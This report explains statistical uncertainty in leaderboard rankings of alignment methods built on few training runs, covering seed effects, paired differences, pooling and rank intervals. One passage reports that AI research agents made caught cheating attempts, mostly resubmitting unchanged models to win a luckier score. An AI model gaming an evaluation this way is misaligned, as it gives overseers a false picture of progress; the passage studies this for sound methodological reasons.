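# Uncertainty in rankings of alignment methods built on few runs

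## How alignment methods are ranked, and what one run can show

An alignment method is a way of training an AI model to stop doing something its developers do not want, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with whatever the user believes. Researchers keep proposing new methods for language models, and papers and public leaderboards rank them by how much they reduce a failure. Other researchers use these rankings to decide what to build on. The rankings are based on scores, and each score comes from training a model and testing it. Repeating the training would change the scores slightly, and sometimes the ranking too.

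The *base model* is the model a method starts from. Elsewhere the term often means a model that has only been pre-trained and cannot yet follow instructions, but in rankings like these it can be a finished chat model. A *run* is one complete training of one base model with one method, plus the evaluation of the resulting model.

Training involves chance because the training examples arrive in random order and any new weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, start from random values. A random-number generator supplies both, and the *seed* is the number that starts the generator. Changing only the seed, say from 42 to 43, produces a slightly different model. Even repeating a run with the same seed can produce a different model. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), a paper on time-series data, used seed 42 for its training runs but warns that a rerun on another system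 may not give identical weights, because the GPU arithmetic was not forced to be deterministic.

### From a trained model to a place in the table

A leaderboard from August 2026 shows how a method gets its rank. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to do alignment research. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five on one failure at a time. An agent read the literature, wrote up a method, got a monitor's approval for its code, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The score went onto a leaderboard that the whole team could read, and the next attempt began. A search ended after 48 hours or when the scores stopped improving. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across ten failures.

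| Failure | Base model | Share of the gap closed by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
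| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

Each row shows the top entry from a separate ranking with its own tests, so comparing percentages across rows means little. Within a ranking, every entry uses the same base model. Chen and colleagues ruled out any model that scored above 0.9 or below 0.05 on one of the benchmarks, then chose the remaining model with the most room to improve.

The score takes two steps. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, with about 200 test items apiece on average. For each benchmark the evaluator works out how much of the distance to a perfect score the training covered:

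share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

One of the hallucination benchmarks checks whether an answer sticks to its source, and the untrained model scored 0.577 on it. A trained model that reached 0.75 would have closed 0.173 / 0.423, or 41% of the gap. The second step combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of their shares. Shares of 41%, 60% and 20% give 37%. If any benchmark stays at or below its starting point, the whole score is zero, so a method has to improve all of them. It also has to pass a check that it has not badly damaged the model's general abilities. The remaining methods are ranked by score.

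This formula is sensitive to small changes when a share is close to zero. Shares of 41%, 60% and 5% give a score of 23%, but if the 5% share falls to 2%, the score drops to 17%. On a benchmark with 200 items and a starting score of 0.577, that fall from 5% to 2% is a difference of two or three answers.

Chen and colleagues do not give the number of seeds behind each entry. It was probably one, since an agent could submit only one model per iteration and the write-up of the winning deception method lists a single seed, 42. For comparison, they also tested 30 ideas from human researchers, training each with three seeds. The rules forbid agents from reporting the best of many seeds, but the paper describes no step that retrains an entry and averages the results. Some agents noticed that luck could help, and one reasoned, "It's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 26 of the 39 cheating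 attempts that the monitors caught, an agent resubmitted something unchanged in the hope of a better score.

In its plain-language summary of the study, Anthropic reports 82% for deception in one run and an average of 85% over several, where a "run" is a whole search of more than 150 attempts. Repeating the search shows how reliably the agents find a good recipe, but not whether the recipe that scored 82% would do so again if trained with another seed. Whole searches also vary a good deal. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' setup one at a time, the results ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%, and they cautioned that repeats of a single condition differed by more than the gaps between conditions.

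### How common single runs are

Most developers publish one run. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined two samples of model cards, the public description pages of models, from the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on the Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing models. Three cards (1.5%) in one sample and none in the other gave results over more than one training run. On two cards, developers disclosed that they had released the best of three seeds, and no card in either sample gave a failure rate for training.

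Cost is the usual reason for reporting so few runs. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports only single runs, "following common practice" in a field where repeating the full training costs too much. *Signal and Noise* (2025) formally defines seed noise as the spread of final scores over runs with different seeds. Because training large models repeatedly is too expensive, the paper proposes a cheaper substitute, which is the variation in score over the last few saved versions of a single run.

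The compute needed for repeat runs is a reasonable excuse for reporting only one run in pre-training, but a weaker one for a method that trains in half an hour. Two extra runs for each of the top ten methods on one of the August 2026 leaderboards would take about ten GPU-hours.

### Spread, standard error and paired differences

The rest of this report relies mainly on four statistical terms. Suppose a team trains one base model with one method, using three different seeds, and gets scores of 60, 64 and 68, which have a mean of 64.

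The *standard deviation* measures how far single scores typically lie from their mean. To calculate it, we square each distance from the mean (−4, 0 and 4), add up the squares (32), divide by one less than the number of scores (2), and take the square root. This gives 4 percentage points (pp), the unit for the difference between two percentages. With a single run, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so one run gives no estimate of the spread between runs.

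The *standard error* measures how far the mean is likely to be from the average over infinitely many runs. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, here 4 / √3, or 2.3 pp. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, built by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value 95% of the time. It extends about two standard errors to either side when there are many observations, but 4.3 when there are only three, because three scores give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. For this method, the interval runs from 54 to 74.

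The same calculation works for test items. A model that passes 140 of 200 items scores 70%, with a standard error of 3.2 pp and an interval from about 64% to 76%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this approach for language models. Many papers still omit it. According to the introduction to *evalci* (2026), a software library for this purpose, researchers have largely treated an evaluation as an exact measurement when it is a noisy estimate.

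The last term is the *paired difference*. Suppose model A passes 140 of the 200 items and model B passes 130, a lead of 5 pp. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the lead is 4.7 pp, so the lead could easily be chance. But both models answered the same questions. Suppose they differ on only 24 of them, with A alone passing 17 and B alone passing 7. Working from the item-by-item differences cuts the standard error to 2.4 pp, and the interval for the lead now runs from just above zero to just under 10 pp. Pairing removes the variation from having drawn hard or easy questions, because it affects both models alike. The review of earlier work in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than unpaired analysis.

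All of this concerns model A and model B, two particular sets of weights, but a ranking of methods is a claim about the training recipes that produced them.

### Five parts of a score

To get from the weights to the recipe, it helps to write a score as a sum:

score = method effect + base-model effect + method-by-model interaction + seed effect + measurement noise

The *method effect* is a method's average performance over all base models of interest and all seeds. Most readers want a ranking to order methods by this effect. The *base-model effect* is how much easier or harder a model is to fix than other models, whatever the method.

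The *method-by-model interaction* is the part of a method's effect that changes from one base model to another. Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report a possible example in *SHARD*. Their method, also called SHARD, has a model rewrite its own unhelpful refusals into safe and useful answers and then trains it on those. They compared it with a rival method, RATIONAL, and had an AI judge pick the more helpful answer. SHARD won 91% of the comparisons and lost 8% on Llama 3.1 8B, but won 25% and lost 52% on Mistral 24B. The ranking of the two methods would therefore reverse depending on which model was used.

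The *seed effect* is the difference in results when only the seed changes and the method and base model stay the same. For example, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same training gave one small model a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. *Measurement noise* is the spread in the score of one fixed trained model. It comes from the choice of test items, the randomness in the model's sampled answers, and the judge that grades them.

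Suppose a table has one base model and one seed per method, and A scores 66 and B scores 60. The base-model effect is the same for both methods, so it cancels in the difference. Four parts remain, and the table gives only their sum, 6. Every line below matches that sum exactly.

| Explanation of A's lead | Method | Interaction | Seed | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the better method | +6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
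| A happens to suit this base model | 0 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| A drew a luckier seed | 0 | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| B is the better method | −3 | +4 | +4 | +1 |

No analysis of the same two runs can determine which of these lines is correct. More seeds would average out the seed effect, but only more base models can separate the method effect from the interaction, because both stay the same as long as the base model does.

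Measurement noise is the only part of the error that a researcher can estimate from a single run, because the run contains hundreds of graded answers, so it is the part that papers report. A confidence interval over test items covers only this noise, the last term in the sum. Suppose measurement noise has a standard deviation of 3 pp and the seed effect has one of 4 pp. The variances of independent errors add, 9 + 16 = 25, so the real standard deviation of a score is 5 pp. An interval over test items would be about ±6 pp when it should be about ±10 pp, even before allowing for the interaction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) estimated several such parts separately and found a standard deviation of 0.15 points for sampling and 2.1 points for the post-training seed.

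Authors often admit that they lack repeated training runs. Manoranjan and colleagues write in an appendix that they did not have enough compute to retrain every model from several seeds. (They had seven models, and one run of the largest, with 70 billion parameters, took about 20 GPU-hours.) Instead, they had the same trained model answer the same 50 prompts five times. Its win rate against the original model's answers ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 66.0% to 75.5% for Phi-4. They call these repeats "sampling seeds", which readers could mistake for five training runs, but they state that the check does not replace retraining. The repeats measure part of the noise term, and the significance tests, which resample prompts 10,000 times, also concern only that term.

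Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, faced the same problem on a larger scale. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They trained eight models on thirteen datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations. Their leaderboard ranks models by susceptibility, where the tables above rank methods, but the same sources of variation apply. To get intervals, they resampled the test items 300 times and recalculated the scores. On that basis, Qwen3-8B, at 0.236, counts as clearly more susceptible than Gemma-3-12B, at 0.220 with an interval from 0.213 to 0.225. They acknowledge that these intervals leave out variation across training seeds. Each model's score averages thirteen training runs, so some of the seed variation should cancel, but these data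 can't show how much because no combination has a second run.

Twelve of the datasets have a harmless twin with the same prompts and good answers. As a precaution, Domingues and colleagues trained each pair with the same seed. This does not rule out training randomness as a cause of differences between the twins, although they conclude that it does. A shared seed fixes only the shuffle and the starting values, and because the texts differ, a shuffle that happens to be lucky for one set may be unlucky for the other. A seed's effect depends on the method and model it is used with, so giving every method in a table seed 42 does not cancel it.

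Which sources of uncertainty matter depends on what the reader plans to do. Someone who plans to use the exact Gemma weights that Chen and colleagues trained against deception can ignore the seed effect and the interaction, because the seed and model are already fixed. They need an interval over test items, computed on tests that weren't used to choose the winner. Someone who plans to run the same recipe on Gemma again also has to include the seed effect. Most people who consult a ranking of methods have a different model, so they have to include both the seed effect and the interaction.

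## How much a score changes when training is repeated

### Where the variation comes from

Training on the same examples in a different order produces a different model, because the model learns in small batches and the effect of each batch depends on the current weights. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, also starts some of those matrices from random values. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has sampled itself, and different answers lead to different updates. Earlier work on BERT, an older language model, found that initial weights and data order both contribute to the variation after fine-tuning, according to the literature review in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026).

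Runs with the same seed can differ because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding along the way can change the last digits of the total. Long training can greatly magnify these differences. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model twice more with its original seed and bit-identical starting weights. They gave all the models the same safety training, measured how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked on each model, and correlated these rates between pairs of models. The correlation was 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed of their safety training. It was 0.814 between models pretrained with different seeds and only slightly higher, 0.844, between models pretrained separately with the same seed.

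The term "seed variance" is slightly misleading, because rerunning a recipe with the same seed can produce a different model. Same-seed repeats probably differ less after a half-hour fine-tune than after pretraining on 100 billion tokens, because rounding differences have much less time to grow.

### Measured sizes

The same researchers built a grid of 150 models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two safety-training seeds per run. The safety-training seed changed only the order of the examples. It accounted for 19% of the variance in how often attacks succeeded (95% interval 11% to 37%), compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 49% for the dataset. The seed had little effect on which prompts worked, but it could change a ranking. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both seeds in only 67% of pairs. Some of those changes are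 measurement noise, because each template had only 5 to 24 prompts.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports the range from 0.73 to 0.82 mentioned earlier. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, without safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds for five passes through the data. After each pass, they gave the model 440 unsafe requests, and the harmfulness score is the share it fulfilled. Scores varied most across seeds for the Llama model after four passes through Dolly.

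That range overstates the usual seed effect because it is the largest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes. It also appears to come from tests at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how random the model's choice of words is), so it includes noise from the sampled answers. A rough calculation separates this noise from the seed effect. Five draws from a bell curve span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a range of 9 pp suggests a standard deviation of 3.9 pp. Sampling one answer to each of 440 requests contributes at most 2.0 pp. Subtracting the sampling variance from the total variance leaves a standard deviation of about 3.3 pp for the seed in this most extreme combination.

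Their broad conclusion held, since fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially for every seed. The Llama models were also more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a team with a single model could have found the opposite. It can even be hard to establish from one run whether a failure occurs at all. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found emergent misalignment consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models.

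Ordinary language tasks show spreads of a similar size. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points in accuracy (a variance of 18.2) over five seeds on its least stable task. The paper also tests the folk belief that 42 is a lucky seed and finds no seed that does better across tasks.

### A ranking that reversed and a lead that held

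A change of seed can also reverse a comparison. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal for Qwen3-8B trained on its own solutions to maths problems. The paper compares two ways of choosing the solutions. STaR keeps those that reach the correct answer. Majority voting, which needs no answer key, keeps those that match the model's most common answer in eight attempts. Both methods can damage the model, so the paper divides the number of problems the model lost the ability to solve (corrupted) by the number it gained (learned). A lower ratio is better.

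With seed 0, majority voting scored 0.55 and STaR 0.70 on 175 matched problems. Majority voting then scored 1.53 with seed 1 and 1.33 with seed 2, while STaR scored 0.74 and 0.45. A paper reporting only seed 0 would have ranked majority voting ahead for its lower score, although a larger test with that seed showed no significant difference. Majority voting changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 pp across the three runs, while STaR raised it by between 5.6 and 6.9 pp. The model answered each problem 128 times, for a total of 22,400 answers, so sampling error is at most a third of a percentage point, too small to explain changes of that size between runs.

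Across three seeds, the ratio averages 1.14 for majority voting and 0.63 for STaR. The difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, which is too small to prove that STaR has the better ratio. But the majority voting results vary enough between seeds to show that one run is a poor guide to the next.

In the same study, majority voting changed accuracy on problems from AIME, a hard maths competition, by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 pp across three seeds. Training on solutions from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, raised it by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 pp, so comparing any one run of each method gives the same ranking.

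In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) found similarly clear differences on safety tests. Their method, also called DACE, trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. It rewards the attacker for varied strategies and keeps old attacks in a pool so that the defender does not forget them. They compared it with a rival method, MAGIC, using three seeds per method on Qwen2.5-7B. One of the MAGIC runs is its original published run. The first four measures in the table are attack success rates.

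| Measure | Difference between means (pp) | Larger seed standard deviation (pp) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 12.83 | 1.55 | 8.3 |
| DAN | 4.01 | 0.39 | 10.3 |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 2.90 | 0.74 | 3.9 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 2.35 | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (answer quality) | 2.78 | 1.12 | 2.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| XSTest (complying with harmless requests) | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.1 |

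Yu and colleagues say they compare each margin with the larger of the two standard deviations. By that measure, the main safety margins are 3 to 10 times the seed spread, so their description of these margins as "one to two orders of magnitude larger" is an exaggeration. The margins are still large enough to establish the order on those four tests. Yu and colleagues rightly dismiss the last two rows as noise and claim only that DACE did not make the model worse at following instructions or helping with harmless requests.

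A lead can be large compared with the spread between seeds and still depend on the judge. Qwen3Guard, the judge for these figures, also supplied the rewards during training. When GPT-4o graded the main models on the WildJailbreak prompts instead, attacks succeeded 26.2% of the time against MAGIC and 25.7% against DACE, which cut DACE's lead from 12.8 points to 0.5. With WildGuard as the judge, the lead was 21 points.

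### How large a lead has to be

Whether a lead is likely to remain when the seeds change depends on its size relative to the spread in scores across seeds. DACE's leads of under 3 percentage points on HarmBench and WildGuardTest are fairly safe in this respect, yet two Llama models trained with identical recipes differed by 9 points.

If two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of *s* across seeds, the difference between single runs of the two has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, because both runs vary randomly. Two equally good methods will differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or 2.8 *s*, in 95% of comparisons. The next table applies this to some of the spreads above, treating each one as exact and the same for both methods.

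| What varied between runs | Standard deviation (pp) | Lead needed with one run each (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of safety-training examples, 1B models, jailbreak success | 2.1 | 6 |
| Seed and sampled answers, Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly, harmfulness (worst case) | 3.9 | 11 |
| Seed, least stable ordinary language task, accuracy | 4.3 | 12 |
| Seed, majority voting on AIME, accuracy | 2.4 | 7 |
| Seed, MAGIC on WildJailbreak, attack success | 1.6 | 4 |

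Many papers report improvements of two or three points based on one run per method. With any of these spreads, a lead that small could easily be due to chance.

With three runs per method, the required lead falls to 1.6 *s* if *s* is already known. Usually, *s* has to be estimated from the same six runs, which raises the required lead to 2.3 times the estimated spread.

### Why more answers from one model do not replace retraining

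Teams that cannot retrain a model often just ask the same trained model the same questions again, as Manoranjan and colleagues did. Individual answers vary a lot. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to each of four fixed models 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five sampling seeds, which affect only how the model picks its words. Depending on the model, the decision to refuse, help partly or comply changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word, the decision changed on 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to GPU rounding and an inconsistent AI judge.

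Most of these changes cancel out in a total. If a quarter of the 876 requests were coin tosses between refusing and complying, the overall refusal rate would still have a standard deviation of only about 0.8 pp. Retraining can change the total more because new weights may make the model slightly more compliant on hundreds of requests at once. Averaging over more requests doesn't remove that shared shift.

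With *m* rounds of sampled answers from one trained model, the variance of the average score is

variance = seed variance + answer variance / *m*

In the earlier example, with 4 pp from the seed and 3 pp from noise, the total was 5 pp. If all the noise came from sampled answers, five rounds of sampling would reduce the total to 4.2 pp and a hundred would reduce it to 4.01 pp. Only another training run could bring it below 4 pp. Domingues and colleagues resampled the test items (the bootstrap), which has the same limitation.

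Treating answers as if they were separate runs can also produce misleadingly low p-values. When Xu and colleagues combined the problems from seeds 1 and 2 in a single test, STaR beat majority voting with a p-value of 0.0076, but they declined to rely on this result. The test treats every problem as independent evidence about the methods, but all the problems within a run are affected by the same chance variation in training, and each method had only two runs.

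### How badly a few runs estimate the spread

Retraining three times still gives only a rough idea of the spread in scores. If scores follow a bell curve, (*n* − 1)*s*² / σ² has a chi-square distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, as eCampusOntario's *10.3 Statistical Inference for a Single Population Variance* explains. Here *n* is the number of runs, *s* is the standard deviation calculated from them, and σ is the true standard deviation. With three runs, this quantity falls between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of cases. The 95% confidence interval for σ therefore runs from *s* × √(2 / 7.38), or 0.52 *s*, to *s* × √(2 / 0.0506), or 6.3 *s*.

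| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | If the estimate is 4 pp |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 times the estimate | 1.8 to 128 pp |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 times | 2.1 to 25 pp |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 times | 2.4 to 11 pp |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 times | 2.8 to 7.3 pp |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 times | 3.0 to 5.8 pp |

Two runs barely constrain the upper limit, which in this example exceeds the whole percentage scale. The intervals also extend further above the estimate than below it. Three runs can easily land close together by luck, so a small reported spread is weak evidence that a method is stable. MAGIC's reported spread of 1.55 pp on WildJailbreak is compatible with a true spread anywhere from 0.8 to 9.7 pp.

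Papers that print "± one standard deviation" after three runs leave readers to allow for this uncertainty themselves.

The chi-square method also assumes a bell curve, and Minitab's *Methods and formulas for 1 Variance* warns that it is inaccurate for other distributions even in very large samples. Training runs sometimes fail outright, and a bell curve fitted to the successful runs would not predict those failures. Xu and colleagues also tried a reinforcement-learning version of majority voting on AIME, and the model collapsed into endless repetition with all three seeds, after one, two and three updates respectively. Scores taken after the first update would have come from one collapsed model and two that still worked. In such cases the individual scores are more informative than a mean and standard deviation.

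### A reported spread of zero

The chi-square interval also does not protect against a fault in the experiment. If the estimated spread is zero, both limits of the interval are zero. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports such a case with OXRL, a framework that trains models with 51 algorithms in the same code. One of them is DPO, a common alignment method that trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO scored exactly 51.18% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with each of the seeds 42, 123 and 456.

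OXRL, which is built on PyTorch, never passed a seed to DistributedSampler, the PyTorch component that decides the order of the training data. DistributedSampler uses seed 0 by default, so every run used the same order. The runs also started from already trained weights, so there were no new weights to set at random, and the arithmetic happened to be deterministic. Three runs with different seeds therefore produced identical results.

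Li repaired the fault and retrained five methods with three seeds each. Li calculated the standard deviations by dividing by the number of runs instead of one less. This makes them too small (Li reports 0.61 for DPO, for example), so the table gives corrected values.

| Method | Score with the fault, every seed (%) | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Standard deviation (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
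| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 0.72 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 0.75 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 2.18 |

The order of the five averages did not change, but SimPO's original score was 4.8 percentage points above its new average, and DPO's was 2.1 points above. Using the same seed for each method did not cancel the seed's effect, because seed 42 gave IPO and DPO their best results and SFT and SimPO their worst.

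Li did not repeat every experiment after the repair. The paper's comparison across model sizes depends on results for the 7-billion-parameter model, and several of these are still reported with "± 0.0". Li also suggests that training is less stable at 3 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, because DPO's spread was larger there. But one of those spreads comes from two runs and the other from three, and if the true spreads were equal, chance would produce a ratio between them at least that large about one time in sixteen.

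A spread of exactly zero between seeds is easy to notice. A fault that fixes the data order but lets the initial weights vary would be harder to spot, because it would leave a plausible spread that is too small. Checking that the order of examples differs between two seeds takes a few minutes and catches both faults.

### Pooling the spread over methods

Few teams can afford ten or twenty runs of each method, but a table of methods often contains that many runs in total. *Pooling* uses them all to estimate one common spread. It measures each score's distance from the mean of its own method, adds up the squares over all methods, and divides by the number of runs minus the number of methods:

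pooled variance = sum of squared distances / (total runs − number of methods)

For Li's 15 repaired runs, the squared distances add up to 21.2. Dividing by 15 − 5 = 10 gives a variance of 2.12 and a standard deviation of 1.46 pp. With ten degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 1.0 to 2.6 pp. DPO's three runs alone give an interval of 0.4 to 4.7 pp.

The pooled value gives a margin for comparing any two of the five methods. The standard error of a difference between two three-run averages is 1.46 × √(2/3), or 1.19 pp, and the 95% interval extends 2.23 standard errors, or 2.7 pp, to each side. SFT's lead of 3.2 pp over KTO exceeds this margin, but its lead of 2.1 pp over IPO and IPO's lead of 1.1 pp over KTO do not.

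All of this assumes that the methods have the same true spread, and three runs per method are too few to test that. The estimates in the table range from 0.27 to 2.18 pp, so the largest variance is 64 times the smallest, but five methods with identical true spreads and three runs each would produce a ratio above 200 about one time in twenty. Elsewhere in Li's study, standard deviations among 20 DPO variants range from 0.60 to 5.13 pp. This is stronger evidence that true spreads differ, although 12 of those variants had identical final losses for all five seeds, so the source of their spread is unclear.

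In some tables, the spread between runs is likely to differ by method. STaR's accuracy gains stayed within 1.3 pp of each other, while majority voting's covered 6.8 pp, and such stability may be a reason to choose a method. Scores near 0% or 100% also have less room to vary. For example, all three DACE models had an attack success rate of 0.0% on the plain harmful requests in WildGuardTest. Pooling the spreads of stable and erratic methods makes the stable methods' scores look less certain than they are and the erratic methods' scores look more certain. Overstating certainty is the more dangerous mistake. Pooling only similar methods with similar scores reduces the problem.

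Pooling is most useful when a table has many entries and few repeats. Ten methods with three runs each give 20 degrees of freedom, enough to place the true spread between 0.77 and 1.44 times the estimate. Leaderboard maintainers could retrain ten entries and apply the pooled estimate to single-run entries, as long as those resemble the retrained ones.

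## Intervals for ranks

A margin like the 2.7 pp above is enough to compare two methods, but a table of 20 methods contains 190 pairs, and most readers only look at which method ranks first. Ranks are computed from noisy scores, so they are uncertain too. A *rank interval* is a range of ranks that contains a method's true rank with a stated probability, usually 95%. The true rank is the one a method would have if researchers could average every method's score over infinitely many runs.

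### Simulated league tables

Statisticians faced this problem in the 1990s, when governments began to publish tables of schools, hospitals and individual surgeons. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) argued in *League Tables and Their Limitations* that people would inevitably turn published scores into rankings, so the ranks needed intervals too. They simulated many plausible sets of scores, ranked each set and looked at how much the ranks varied.

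Goldstein and Spiegelhalter gave the example of 17 heart surgeons in New York. Their patients' death rates ranged from 1.0% to 5.5% after adjustment for how ill the patients were, but only five of the surgeons could be placed with confidence in the upper or lower half of the list. Earlier reviewers had noticed that 46% of New York's surgeons switched halves within a year, and took this as a sign that the adjustment for illness was inaccurate. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter replied that so much movement is inevitable when the people in a ranking perform about equally well.

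*Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 1998) applies the same approach to 52 fertility clinics in the UK. It explains the method with three imaginary clinics, whose observed success rates and 95% intervals are 4% (3% to 5%) for A, 5% (3% to 7%) for B and 6% (3% to 10%) for C. In each round, a computer draws one possible true rate for each clinic from a bell curve centred on its observed rate, then ranks the clinics by those draws. Over 10,000 rounds, C came first in 70%, B in 21% and A in 9%, so there is a 30% chance that the clinic with the best observed rate is not the best clinic. For a longer table, the program sorts each clinic's 10,000 simulated ranks and removes the 250 lowest and 250 highest, and the remaining ranks form the 95% rank interval.

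The real clinics' live birth rates ranged from 4.9% to 23.7% of treatments, and 18 of the 52 clinics had a 95% interval that excluded the national average. Their ranks were still very uncertain. Bourne Hall, 25th from the bottom after 1,315 treatments, had a rank interval from 15th to 36th. Southmead General was sixth from the top after only 82 treatments, and Marshall and Spiegelhalter could not say with confidence that it belonged in the top half. Only King's College Hospital, with 1,453 treatments, was clearly in the bottom quarter. The clinic in last place had given just 147 treatments, too few to place it there with confidence.

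Small changes in the rates also produced large changes in rank. The Sheffield clinic dropped 22 places when its birth rate fell by 4.2 percentage points from one year to the next, a change that could have been due to chance. Only five of the 47 clinics with results for both years had a significant change in their birth rate.

### Why overlapping score intervals mislead

Many leaderboards print an interval next to each score. Two methods can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap, although readers tend to treat them as tied. Suppose two methods score 60 and 67, each with a standard error of 2 pp. Their 95% intervals overlap, running from 56.1 to 63.9 and from 63.1 to 70.9. The standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 pp, so the 95% interval for the lead of 7 pp runs from 1.5 to 12.5 and excludes zero.

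The overlap check adds the two margins of error, as if both scores were likely to be wrong by the full margin in opposite directions. For two equally precise scores, it requires a lead of 3.9 standard errors, while a proper test of the difference requires 2.8. The intervals of two equally good methods would fail to overlap only 0.6% of the time, so for a single pair the check is much stricter than a test at the usual 5% level.

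This check is too lenient for a whole table. If 20 methods were all equally good, a reader who checked all 190 pairs this way would expect to find about one false difference.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter fixed the first problem by drawing narrower intervals, which extend 1.4 standard errors to each side when scores are equally precise. Two of these intervals just touch when the difference between the scores reaches significance at the 5% level. About two-thirds of pairs of intervals still overlapped for exam results from 325 schools and colleges, adjusted for the students' earlier grades. These intervals suit a parent choosing between two particular schools. Someone who used them to compare every pair in a table of 20 equally good methods would find nine or ten false differences on average.

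They also objected to comparing each school with the average, because two schools can both be compatible with the average and still differ clearly from each other. The same applies to methods on a leaderboard.

A method's rank depends only on whether it is better or worse than each of the others, so it makes sense to build rank intervals from the differences in score between methods. In simulations, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2021, *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*) found that starting from intervals for the individual scores generally gave much wider rank intervals. Working with differences also allows results to be paired by question when all models answer the same questions.

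### From pairwise tests to a rank interval

Mogstad and colleagues illustrate their approach with five US commuting zones, which are areas where people live and work. They rank the zones by upward mobility, a measure of how well children from poorer families do as adults.

| Zone | Estimated mobility | Standard error | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
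| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4 to 5 |

Trenton has the third-best estimate of the five zones. Linton is significantly better than Trenton and Albany is significantly worse, but the data don't show whether Gordon and Jordan are better or worse. Trenton could therefore rank second, third or fourth. Jordan's estimate is so imprecise that Jordan could even rank last.

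Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, apply the same idea to AI models, using a procedure that the statistician Sture Holm described in 2013. In a table of *M* methods, the 95% interval for one method takes four steps:

1. Compare the method with each of the other *M* − 1 in two one-sided tests. One test asks whether the rival is better, the other whether it is worse. Each gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large in that direction if the two methods were equally good.
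2. Sort the *M* − 1 p-values from the "better" tests, smallest first. Compare the smallest with 0.025 / (*M* − 1), the next with 0.025 / (*M* − 2), and so on, and stop at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. The rivals before that point count as better.
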